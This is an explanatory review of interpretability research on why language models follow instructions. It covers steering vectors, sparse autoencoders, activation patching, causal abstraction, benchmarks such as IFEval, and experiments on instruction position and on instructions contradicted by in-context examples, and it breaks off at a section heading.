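# Explaining how language models follow instructions: prompts, activations and concepts

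## Three ways to explain why a model follows an instruction

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of documents, then train it further to respond to requests. A model follows an instruction when its output satisfies what the prompt asks for, such as a language, a format or a required word. Researchers disagree about what would explain this. Some of their explanations concern the wording of the prompt, some concern the numbers the model computes while processing it, and some concern the meanings those numbers represent.

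A researcher who studies prompts might give a model a sentence in another language with the request "Translate the sentence to French". The researcher then rewords the request ("Convert this sentence to French", or the same thing in German), moves it before or after the sentence, and counts how often the model answers in French. The resulting explanation is that one phrasing, in one position, works more often than another. Anyone who writes prompts can use this explanation, but it doesn't cover why that phrasing works better.

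A researcher who studies activations looks inside the model, at the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text at each stage of processing. The researcher can record these activations for prompts with and without the request for French, take the difference, and add it to the activations on a new prompt that never mentions French. If the model responds in French, the difference is a working steering vector. The explanation is then a claim about control, namely that adding this vector at this stage produces French.

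An explanation by concepts would identify what the numbers stand for and trace how they lead to the answer. For the single word "cloud", the explanation might be that "French" in the request activates a representation of the French language, "cloud" activates a representation of clouds that belongs to no particular language, and later stages combine the two into "nuage". Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, use "concept" for a human-understandable description of a regularity that the model learned in training and represents. The explanation of "nuage" is therefore true only if the model contains something that corresponds to each of its parts. This has to be checked, because a person could explain a human translator's answer in the same way without having examined the translator or the model.

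Knowing a model's low-level operations is not enough to explain its behavior either. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that engineers know the matrix multiplications that turn input into output but still fail to predict many of the models' abilities. They draw on David Marr, who held that one must study an information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure and representations it uses to solve it, and the physical material that runs the procedure. Concepts belong to the second of these levels.

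In *SAIF* (February 2025), He, Zhao and colleagues argued that prompt studies and activation studies of large language models (LLMs) both "fail to explain the inner workings of how LLMs follow instructions" at the level of concepts. They argued that prompt studies yield advice on phrasing, while activation studies yield a way to steer models. They proposed splitting activations into parts that people can name.

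The criticism matters in practice because someone who knows only that a phrasing or a vector usually works cannot tell when the model will ignore the instruction. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, give the example of a fitness planner that must leave out exercises that strain a user's bad knees. They also note that GPT-4 followed only around 80% of a set of simple, checkable instructions, and smaller models 30 to 40%. Those rates are for models from 2023 and 2024, but failures have remained hard to predict. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes three attempts to predict them in two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models were overconfident when asked to rate their own chance of success from 0 to 9. A measure of how familiar the prompt was to the model barely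 beat chance, and a classifier that used the model's activations showed some promise but was not reliable. A concept-level explanation ought to do better, since a missing representation of "French" would be visible before the first wrong word, but this still needs to be tested.

### From request to reply

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and stores as the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. An embedding step then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second network processes the result. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both sports and animals, then lose the animal features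 if "baseball" came earlier.

Each layer adds its output to the vector it received. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write the update as

h_i^(j) = h_i^(j−1) + f_j(h_1^(j−1), …, h_i^(j−1))

where h_i^(j) is the vector of token i after layer j, and f_j is the computation of that layer. The running sum for a token is its residual stream. Because layers work by addition, a researcher can add a vector between two layers, and the later layers will process it as they process the output of any earlier layer. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. "Nuage" therefore begins with the token "nu".

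A model trained only to predict text may continue "Translate the sentence to French" with another textbook exercise instead of a translation. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model further on requests paired with good responses. Developers often add a stage in which people rate the model's outputs, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

A model can also produce French without any instruction. Dumas and colleagues used prompts that list word pairs, such as "computer" with "ordinateur" and "ant" with "fourmi", and end with "cloud" and a blank, which the model fills with "nuage". Researchers call this in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from examples in the prompt while its weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same. Much of the evidence about translation comes from such prompts, and findings from them may not apply to written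 requests. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) addressed this problem by taking a method for extracting task vectors from examples and extending it to written task prompts.

### Linear probes and steering vectors

The simplest tool for reading activations is the linear probe. A researcher collects activations h from many prompts, labels each one by whether the model followed the instruction, and fits weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b is high for successes and low for failures. The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure. If three successes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.5 and 0.2, the success scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is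 1. A high AUROC means that the activations contain information about success, but not necessarily that the model uses it.

Steering vectors usually come from a difference in means. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, write pairs of prompts that differ only in the instruction, for example a request for facts about Lionel Messi with and without the demand for valid JSON (a data format). They record the residual stream at the last token of each prompt in a chosen layer, and compute

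v = (1/N) Σ (x_i⁺ − x_i)

where x_i⁺ is the activation with the instruction, x_i the activation without it, and N the number of pairs. Averaging over many base requests should cancel whatever is particular to Messi.

An invented example with two pairs of prompts and two numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. Suppose the activations are (1, 2) and (3, 0) without "Translate the sentence to French", and (3, 7) and (7, 3) with it. The differences are (2, 5) and (4, 3). Their mean is v = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the direction of length one is u = (0.6, 0.8). Now suppose a new prompt without the instruction has the activation (2, 1). For instructions about format or language, Stolfo and colleagues choose the steering strength so that the steered activation reaches the average position along u of the prompts that contain the instruction. That average is 7 here and the new prompt's position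 is 2, so the researcher adds 5u = (3, 4), which gives a steered activation of (5, 5).

He and colleagues criticise this line of work a little too harshly, since Stolfo and colleagues did examine what their vectors represented by computing which tokens each one makes more likely. The vector for answering in German made German words such as "die" and "im" more likely, while the vector for Urdu did the same for "Islam" and "Pakistan". The Urdu vector seems to contain associations with a country and a religion as well as a language, which a researcher who only counted Urdu replies would have missed.

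Vectors taken from in-context examples give considerable control over a model without explaining how it performs a task. In one model that *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) examined, accuracy at translating English words into French was 0.04 with neither examples nor a vector, 0.88 with examples in the prompt, and 0.78 with a single vector in place of the examples. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found nearly equal accuracy with examples (0.83) and with a vector (0.84), but the vector did worse (0.35 against 0.54) when the task combined both directions of translation. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that such vectors have almost no effect when added in late layers, and concludes that they activate components in the middle layers, which then carry out the task. The vector is rather like the name of a procedure in a computer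 program, which one can call without knowing the steps it runs.

A failed attempt at steering is also hard to interpret. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the intervention fixed and varied only the activations used to build the vector. This substantially changed how well steering worked, across three models and four families of tasks. So when a vector for an instruction has no effect, the model may still represent the instruction well, and the researcher may have recorded activations at the wrong place.

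### Sparse autoencoders

A steering vector is one undivided direction, and reading single entries of an activation does not help much, because models pack many concepts into combinations of the same few numbers. Feldhus and Kopf give this packing its usual name, superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo it. It rewrites an activation vector z as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. In the notation of He and colleagues, the encoder and the decoder are

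a(z) = σ(z W_enc + b_enc)

SAE(z) = a(z) W_dec + b_dec

The encoder multiplies z by a matrix W_enc, adds constants b_enc, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The output, a(z), is a list far longer than z with only a few nonzero entries. The decoder uses these entries as weights on the rows of W_dec. Each row is a direction in the model's activation space, which researchers call a feature. The reconstruction SAE(z) is imperfect, so z = SAE(z) + ε, where ε is the error.

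Suppose b_dec is zero and the encoder gives weight to only two features for the steered activation (5, 5) from earlier: weight 5 to one with direction (0.6, 0.8) and weight 2 to one with direction (1, 0). The decoder returns 5(0.6, 0.8) + 2(1, 0) = (3, 4) + (2, 0) = (5, 4), so the error is (0, 1). If people have named the two features "French" and "sentence", they can describe most of this activation in words. Their description leaves out the error, which the model may still depend on.

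Feature names are also hypotheses. To name a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly, and a person or another language model summarises what those texts have in common. Feldhus and Kopf warn that language models often write summaries that are too broad. An early project labelled the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL (neurons are the model's own units, whereas features are learned afterwards), but only about 1,000 labels predicted their neuron's activity with a score of at least 0.8 out of 1. Features were meant to be easier to name than neurons, but they have critics too. Feldhus and Kopf cite negative results in which sparse autoencoders did worse than plain linear probes.

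### Causal intervention

A probe or a named feature shows that something in the activations correlates with French. To find out whether it contributes to the French output, a researcher has to change it and check whether the output changes. This is called a causal intervention. Two examples are adding a steering vector and activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies activations from one run into the other.

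Dumas and colleagues used patching to test something close to the story about "nuage". One prompt asked Llama 2 7B, an open model with 32 layers, to translate "book" from German to Italian. The other asked it to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the residual stream of the last token from the Italian run into the Chinese run, one layer at a time, and repeated this for 200 such pairs of prompts. When they copied at layers 0 to 11, the model still produced the Chinese word for lemon. Between layers 12 and 16 it produced "limone", the Italian for lemon, and from about layer 16 onwards it produced "libro", the Italian for book. So the language of the answer enters the residual stream before the thing to be translated.

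This pattern fits a model that represents meaning and language separately, but it also fits one that translates directly from "French lemon" to "Chinese lemon" without a shared concept of a lemon. To distinguish the two, Dumas and colleagues averaged the representation of one concept over several languages and patched in the average. If the representations were tied to particular languages, their average should be an unusable mixture, but translation improved. This is good evidence for language-independent concepts, at least for single words and prompts made of examples. The order of events may be particular to this task, since Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work on recalling facts that found the opposite order.

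In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, including translation and "opposite of". They built two kinds of vector from attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention in a layer. Function vectors came from the heads with the largest causal effect on the answer. Concept vectors came from the heads whose activity was most similar across prompts with the same relation, whether the prompts were in English, in another language or in multiple-choice form. The two sets of heads hardly overlapped, and in each of four models the top five of each kind had no heads in common.

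In their example with the word "salty", the prompt mixed pairs of opposites with translations into French, and Llama 3.1 70B leaned towards the French translation. A function vector for "opposite of" raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points when it was taken from English examples. When taken from French examples, it favoured the beginnings of French words instead, and when taken from multiple-choice questions, it mostly favoured an opening bracket. The concept vector raised the probability of "sweet" in all three cases, by 49, 54 and 35 points. This supports He and colleagues, because a vector that controls the output well may combine the concept with the prompt's language and format. But it also complicates their view, because the heads that best represented the concept were not the ones that chiefly drove the answer. Finding a clean representation of "French" would therefore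 not yet explain why a model writes French.

### IFEval and the models under study

All these methods need a way to decide whether the model followed the instruction. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction that a simple program can check. For example, the program checks "In your entire response, refrain from the use of any commas" by looking for a comma. Other instructions require a number of words, certain keywords or a particular language. Strict scoring checks the unmodified response. Loose scoring also checks versions with formatting marks, the first line or the last line removed, in every combination, and accepts the response if any version passes. This allows a correct answer that opens with "Sure, here it is:" to pass, but it can also accept a response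 that is one line too long.

Such checks are objective but narrow. A program that checks whether a reply is in French can't tell whether it translates the sentence. A good score may also reflect practice on these instructions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) tested models on unfamiliar constraints and found that most had overfitted to a small set of constraints. Newer benchmarks put more requirements in each prompt. *LIFT* (2026) lists one with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt, compared with one to three in IFEval. Research on activations has mostly used simple instructions, where a failure is easy to recognise.

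This work has also mostly used small models. Recording and changing activations requires access to a model's weights, and most of the experiments used open models with roughly 0.5 to 13 billion parameters (the individual weights), far fewer than the leading systems of 2026 have. Dumas and colleagues and Opiełka and colleagues repeated some of their tests on models with 70 billion parameters or slightly more, but the tasks still involved single words and short relations, which are much simpler than the requests people make of the leading systems.

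## What a concept-level explanation has to show

Someone who says that a model answered in French because the request activated the concept "French" could be wrong in several ways. The model may have no such concept, or it may have one that plays no part in the answer. Researchers have no agreed test for explanations of this kind, but the literature on interpretability (the study of how AI systems work inside) gives reasons for five requirements:

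1. The researcher identifies the concept independently of the effect that it should explain.
2. The concept stays the same when someone rewords the instruction.
3. Adding or removing the concept changes the model's behaviour more than control interventions do.
4. The concept predicts how the model will respond to new instructions and when it will fail.
5. The account traces the steps from the instruction to the output and states how much it leaves unexplained.

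How strictly to apply them depends on what kind of claim a concept-level explanation makes.

### The level at which concepts belong

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's three levels to these systems. At the computational level, researchers usually start from the training objective, next-token prediction, and ask what an ideal solution would look like. The objective accounts for some odd errors. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A computational explanation of the French example would be that French usually follows a request for French in the training text, so a good predictor continues in French. That may well be true, but two models could both fit this explanation and produce their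 answers by different procedures.

Those procedures and their representations, including the concept "French", belong to the algorithmic level. The direction in activation space that carries the concept belongs to the implementation level, along with the model's units and weights. Ku and colleagues place activation patching and sparse autoencoders at the implementation level too, so most of the evidence about instruction following comes from that level, while the claim about concepts is at the algorithmic level. They concede that neural networks blur the line between the two. Still, finding an active direction in layer 14 is evidence about concepts only if the researcher can also make a case for what the direction represents and how later layers use it.

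The algorithmic methods that Ku and colleagues recommend come from cognitive psychology and need no access to activations. In one experiment, researchers asked models to match the names "Julia" and "Ben" with words such as "wedding" and "salary". GPT-4 often gave the domestic words to Julia and the office words to Ben, although it answered cautiously when asked directly whether women are poor at management. Prompt studies can therefore yield more than the advice on phrasing that He and colleagues say they are limited to. A good prompt experiment could show that a model treats "French" and "the language of Molière" alike, though not where or how it does so.

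### An active concept and a goal

Another difficulty is that a concept can be active without representing an instruction. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes concepts from propositional attitudes. A proposition combines concepts into something that can be true or false, and an attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it or wanting it to be true. In his example, the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, but they could be part of either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

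The same problem arises with "Answer in French", "Do not answer in French" and "This sentence is in French". The concept "French" is presumably active in all three cases, but only the first should give the model the goal that its answer be in French. The last gives it something more like a belief. An explanation that cites only the active concept would predict a French answer every time. The explanation also has to include which proposition the concept is part of, and that the model treats this proposition as a goal. Chalmers doesn't think having such a goal requires a conscious mind. In a broad sense, even a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70.

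He proposes "thought logging" as a long-term aim, in which one system lists another's most relevant attitudes as they change. For the French request, a log might contain the judgement that the source sentence is in German, with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.95, and the goal that the answer be in French. No existing method can produce such a log reliably. A linear probe needs labelled examples, and a researcher can label whether a sentence is in French by reading it, but has no comparable record of which goals a model has. A researcher who labels prompts by their instructions assumes that the model adopts every goal it receives, and one who labels them by the model's answers treats every French answer as proof of the goal.

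Sparse autoencoders list many concepts at once but don't show how the concepts combine. Chalmers describes a partial remedy by Feng and colleagues, who used probes to find which name a model had bound to which country, and so recovered facts such as "Greg lives in Italy". This worked for facts in a small artificial world, but it isn't obvious how to extend it to goals. Models can also write out their reasoning, including their goals, in sentences, but these texts often misstate the reasons for an answer.

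Another account of goals, from philosophy, is that a system wants something roughly when it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. Suppose we tell a model in the prompt that a new gadget is called a "plonque" in French and a "Plunk" in German. If the model has the goal of answering in French, it should write "plonque". But writing "plonque" would be weak evidence of that goal, since the model might just copy the word nearest to "French". As a simpler precaution, many experiments could compare requests for French with prompts that only mention it.

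### Identifying "French" independently

If a researcher searches for whatever direction makes replies French and names it "French", it is circular to say that the model replied in French because this direction was active. The researcher needs evidence for the name other than the direction's effect on replies. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses three criteria for saying that an internal state represents a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state can misrepresent the property.

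For the French example, the state should be active when the user requests French, and the model should rely on it when choosing words. The third criterion allows the concept to explain mistakes. If a user asks for Catalan and the state for "French" becomes active, the French reply is an error with an identifiable cause. The steering vectors of Stolfo and colleagues meet this criterion fairly well, because they come from differences between prompts and not from a search for French output. But the difference between prompts with and without the instruction also includes whatever else the instruction adds, such as the presence of any instruction at all. To isolate "French", the researcher would have to compare requests for French with requests for other languages.

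The question is different for features of sparse autoencoders, because their names come from the texts that activate them. Feldhus and Kopf sort the tests of such names into five families. In predictive simulation, another language model receives the name and a text, and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, but a high score may reflect the simulator's skill as much as the quality of the name. In other tests, researchers measure how similar the name is to a known correct label, or ask people whether it is plausible and readable.

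The remaining families are more useful for instructions. Input-based tests check whether the feature is active on everything its name covers and nothing else. A feature named "request for French" should be active on "en français, s'il vous plaît" but not on "I spent a year in France". Output-based tests amplify the feature and check whether the output changes as its name implies, for example whether French words become more likely. Feldhus and Kopf consider output-based tests the most rigorous, and note that most automated measures are still correlational.

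A feature's name can pass one kind of test and fail the other. One feature may respond to French text, another to the English words "in French", and a third may make the model write French. A careless labeller could call all three "French", but only a connection between the second and the third would explain instruction following. Failing to find a feature is also weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Chalmers reports that a very large autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had dedicated features for just over half of London's 32 boroughs, which is a poor reason to conclude that the model had no information about the others.

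### Rewording the request

A representation that appears only with one phrasing is a poor candidate for a concept. Chalmers makes this criticism of a method that locates facts in a model by corrupting its activations and then restoring them layer by layer. Researchers used it to find where a model stored the location of the Eiffel Tower, then edited those layers so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The edited model produced advice to fly to Rome to see it. But it didn't continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", and models edited this way handled "cheese" and "fromage" separately. The edit seems to have changed a one-way link between particular words rather than a belief about the tower.

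For the French example, the researcher could reword the request as "Put this in the language of Molière" and check whether the same representation becomes active. The function vectors of Opiełka and colleagues failed a similar test because their effect changed with the language and format of the examples. But a very broad representation would pass too easily. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, also responds to other bridges. A feature for "French" that responded equally to Italian would become active for any rewording, but it would not explain why the answer was in French.

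The activations for "Convert this to French" should resemble those for "Put this in the language of Molière" more than those for "Convert this to Italian", even though the French and Italian requests differ by only one word. Activations for requests with the same meaning need not be identical, since every change of wording alters them a little.

### Control interventions

Adding the concept "French" should make the model answer in French when the prompt didn't ask for it, and removing the concept should stop the model from answering in French when the prompt did. Neither result means much without a comparison, because a large enough vector in almost any direction will disrupt a model, and a disrupted model may well fail to write French. So the researcher should also add a random vector of the same length, a vector for Italian, and a vector from prompts that only mention France. The vector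 for French should produce French more often than any of these.

Experiments that remove a concept need equally specific controls. If the model can no longer translate at all, the researcher has removed more than the choice of language. If it continues to answer in French, the concept may still have contributed to the original answer, because the model may have a second way to produce it.

In another control, the researcher repeats the same analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method also finds "French" there, the original finding is worth little. This control has been important in the debate about causal abstraction, the most precise account so far of what it means for a network to use concepts.

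### Causal abstraction

The researcher starts by writing down a procedure that the network might follow. A simple procedure for translating words has two inner variables, the meaning M of the source word and the target language L, and outputs the word for M in L. The next step is to find parts of the network that correspond to M and L, and to check that changing those parts has the same effect as changing the variables. With N for the network and A for the procedure, the condition of Geiger and colleagues is

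τ(Run(N_i)) = Run(A_ω(i))

where i is an intervention on the network, ω turns it into an intervention on the procedure, and τ turns the network's state into values of the variables. Changing the network and translating the result should give the same answer as translating the change and running the procedure.

The usual test takes the new value from another prompt. Suppose one prompt asks for "cloud" in French and another asks for "lemon" in Italian. If L in the first prompt takes its value from the second, the procedure outputs "nuvola", the Italian for "cloud". The researcher makes the corresponding swap inside the network and checks whether it also outputs "nuvola". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the procedure agree. Dumas and colleagues copied a token's whole residual stream, whereas this test replaces only the part that should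 carry the language.

The part of an activation that encodes a concept rarely consists of separate neurons, so researchers first rewrite the activations in different coordinates using a reversible function φ, called an alignment map. Suppose an activation has two numbers. Their sum encodes the language and their difference encodes the word. The French prompt gives (5, 1), with sum 6 and difference 4. The Italian prompt gives (2, 8), with sum 10. Replacing only the French prompt's sum with the Italian prompt's gives sum 10 and difference 4, which is the activation (7, 3). Distributed alignment search learns such a map by training it until the network's outputs match the procedure's as often as possible.

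Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for instance whether both pairs consist of identical objects. The natural procedure is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. No grouping of neurons matched this procedure, but the activations did match it after they were rotated. A rotation is a linear map, the only kind most studies allow.

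Nothing in the definition requires this, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed what happens without the restriction. They proved that any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly under some alignment map, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
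- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, the activations still contain the whole prompt, so a flexible enough map can determine the target language from them and then select an activation that leads to the required word. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

Their experiments went further than the theorem, since some of the networks couldn't do the task at all. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, while linear maps came close to that only on a fully trained model. This seems to favor linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues admit that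 they can't give a principled argument for preferring them. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so the maps may have learned some of the task themselves.

### Predicting new instructions and failures

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it defeats their account. In their view, a network does implement every algorithm that a map can match to it, in the minimal sense that someone could control the network through the algorithm's variables. But a network can implement an algorithm that doesn't explain its behaviour. People want an explanation to cover unobserved cases, including what the system will do after more training. If a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by the procedure above, she should be able to judge pairs of arrows once she can tell up from down. If she can't, the procedure was the wrong explanation of her earlier success.

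They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how well models would do on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira. Results from Sutter and colleagues also support the reply. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained none of the names from training. It worked on test data that resembled the training data, so a routine test on held-out examples would not have revealed this failure.

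The reply is convincing but incomplete, because it leaves open how different the new cases must be. In the French example, a researcher could fit the map on requests to translate single words into French or Italian, then test it on whole sentences, other phrasings and a language not used in the fitting. Cases where the model fails to follow the instruction are an even better test. If the part of the network that corresponds to L indicates English although the user asked for French, the researcher should predict an English answer.

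Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions into one apparent concept. In the paper's thought experiment, a model writes "is" after "the man" or "the woman" and "are" after plurals. One direction controls the verb form, and another encodes gender without affecting anything later in the model.

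Suppose, with invented numbers, that the value along the verb direction is −1 for "is" and +1 for "are", and the value along the gender direction is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman". The map uses two features, gender plus verb and gender minus verb. Both "man" and "woman" take "is", so the sum is −4 and the difference −2 for "man", and the sum is 2 for "woman". If the researcher replaces the sum for "man" with the sum for "woman" and keeps the difference, gender becomes 0 and verb becomes 2, so the model writes "are". The test would suggest that gender controls whether the verb is plural, although changing "man" to "woman" in an actual sentence leaves the verb as "is". Sutter and colleagues found such parasite features in real models when using linear maps, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

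The same error is possible with "French". A model needs to detect that a source text is in French, and something else in the model determines the language of the reply. A map could merge the two and make them look like one concept with both functions.

### Tracing the steps and measuring the remainder

Researchers can rule this out by following the computation from the word "French" in the request to the state that represents it, and from there to the components that make French words more likely. A circuit is a group of components that together perform a task. A description of a circuit is always simpler than the circuit, so it should come with a measure of error. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) counts an interpretation as η-faithful if its output differs from the circuit's by less than η. By this definition every circuit is a perfect interpretation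 of itself, which the paper notes is not very useful, so a small error is impressive only if the interpretation is much simpler than the network.

The most accurate account isn't always the best explanation. Suppose a model usually translates into French on request but replies in English when the source text is very long. A researcher could add "unless the text is long" to the procedure and fit every case. Or the researcher could keep the simple procedure and say that the model sometimes misrepresents the target language. Geiger and colleagues point out that a state can misrepresent something only if the researcher prefers an account that the network doesn't follow perfectly. But the second account is justified only if the state for the target language changes in exactly those long texts where the reply is in English.

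Few explanations come near this standard. Feldhus and Kopf regard automatically describing whole circuits in words as an unsolved problem. One of the best-known circuits, in the 2019 model GPT-2 small, handles sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. People traced and labelled it by hand.

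## Experiments on the prompt: moving, contradicting and replacing words

The simplest causal intervention on a language model is to change one thing about its prompt, and researchers can do this even with commercial models. They have moved instructions, contradicted them, and replaced single words in them.

### Moving the instruction

Early instruction-tuning data usually placed the instruction before the text it applied to. In *Instruction Position Matters in Sequence Generation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) suspected that a model translating a long text would stop following such an instruction, because attention tends to be stronger between nearby tokens. They trained models with 1.7 to 13 billion parameters on translation and summarisation, once with the instruction before the source text and once with it after. Putting it after raised LLaMA 7B's score for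 English-to-Chinese translation from 23.8 to 30.5 BLEU (a measure of overlap with a reference translation, out of 100). Most other gains on the same test set were under 1.5 points. Two linguists also judged 1,000 translations and found hallucinations in 4.8% with the instruction first and 1.7% with it last.

To explain this, Liu and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to rewrite the probability of a response:

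p(response | input, instruction) ≈ p(response) · p(instruction | response, input) · constant

The second factor is high when the response makes clear which instruction it answers. They argue that a model trained with the instruction last learns this factor, while one trained with it first learns how well the response covers the input. But Bayes' theorem allows either decomposition for either order, so the algebra can't explain why the order matters. Their attention maps are better evidence, since the model trained with the instruction last attended to it more while responding. They trained a separate model for each order, so their result is about learning and may not hold when a user moves an instruction in a prompt to a model that is already trained.

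Several studies, including *SAIF*, have tested whether an instruction's position affects how well finished models follow it, and their results disagree. In *MGAL* (2026), models filled blanks in long documents better when the instruction was closer to the blank. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent relation between an instruction's place in a list and whether models followed it. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), moving a block of 160 rules from the system message (where a developer configures the model) to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points in Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 in Gemini Flash. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports compliance between 26% and 65% for four placements, but the placement with the highest compliance repeated the instruction, and the instruction's content explained four times as much of the variance as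 its position.

Some of the disagreement may come from the boundaries between messages. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models pairs of contradictory lines. When both lines were in one message, the first won 72 to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When each line had its own message, the first won 23 to 63% of the time.

### Contradicting the instruction with examples

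*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests whether models follow an instruction when examples in the conversation contradict it. In the simplest test, the user asks the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then add N questions and write "EU" as the answer to each. Finally, the model answers a new question freely. The researchers used twelve values of N from 1 to 50, with 35 sets of questions for each, for a total of 420 trials per model and instruction. The main result is the share of trials in which the model followed the instruction rather than the examples.

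The experiment covered 13 models and 13 instructions, plus three more instructions tested on three of the models. Five of the 13 instructions asked for a fixed phrase. The other eight set a task, such as translating each question into Russian when the examples showed translations into French, or writing JavaScript when the examples used Python. Averaged over all the numbers of contrary examples tested, models followed the fixed-phrase instructions between 1% (Qwen3 235B) and 99% (Llama 3.3 70B) of the time, and the task instructions between 4% (Hermes-4 70B) and 70% (Llama 3.3 70B). The rate for fixed phrases fell to half or less after a single contrary example for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and after 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

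The content of the instruction also mattered. Models followed "I love being helpful" in 32% of trials and "I hate being helpful" in 18%. They followed "The earth is round" in 33% and "The earth is flat" in 23%. The gap was largest in Claude Opus 4.6, which followed the friendly or true instructions 87% of the time and the reversed ones 6%. Camassa and Shiller conclude that models keep to an instruction for longer when it agrees with the values they acquired in training. However, reversing the instruction also reversed the examples. Perhaps Claude avoids copying "I hate being helpful" from the examples, rather than following "I love being helpful" especially firmly. Testing both instructions against neutral examples could separate these explanations.

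General capability predicted little about how well models followed instructions. For fixed phrases, instruction following had no significant correlation with GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, or with IFBench, the set of unfamiliar constraints from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. For tasks, the correlation was 0.35 with GPQA (p = 0.24) and 0.55 with IFBench (p = 0.052). With only 13 models, the analysis could easily miss a moderate relation, so these results don't show that capability is irrelevant. Training does seem to matter. OLMo 3.1 32B followed task instructions 4% of the time after training on example responses, and 22% after further training on which of two responses is preferable. A final stage of reinforcement learning did not raise this further. Letting a model reason before it answered raised Hermes-4 70B from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases and GPT-5.2 from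 57% to 92% on tasks.

Camassa and Shiller also tested why most models resisted the examples better on tasks. A task requires the model to use the question and leads to longer, more varied answers. To separate these two possible explanations, they added three instructions. One was to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", which uses the question but needs only a one-word answer. The other two were to write a few sentences of random facts, which produces varied text without using the question.

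| Instruction | Uses the question | Varied sentences | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "USA" | no | no | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question | yes | no | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Random facts (two versions) | no | yes | 42%, 40% | 79%, 94% | 51%, 73% |
| Tasks (average) | mostly | yes | 38% | 57% | 70% |

In Gemma and GPT-5.2, varied output accounted for most of the difference. Llama shows the opposite pattern, which Camassa and Shiller attribute to its being near the ceiling, but 51% is far from it. So their conclusion that variety is the main cause of robustness rests on two models. They suggest that one-word answers are vulnerable to induction heads, while longer answers depend on more abstract function vectors. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Their explanation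 is plausible, but they didn't examine any activations.

### System messages, bosses and majorities

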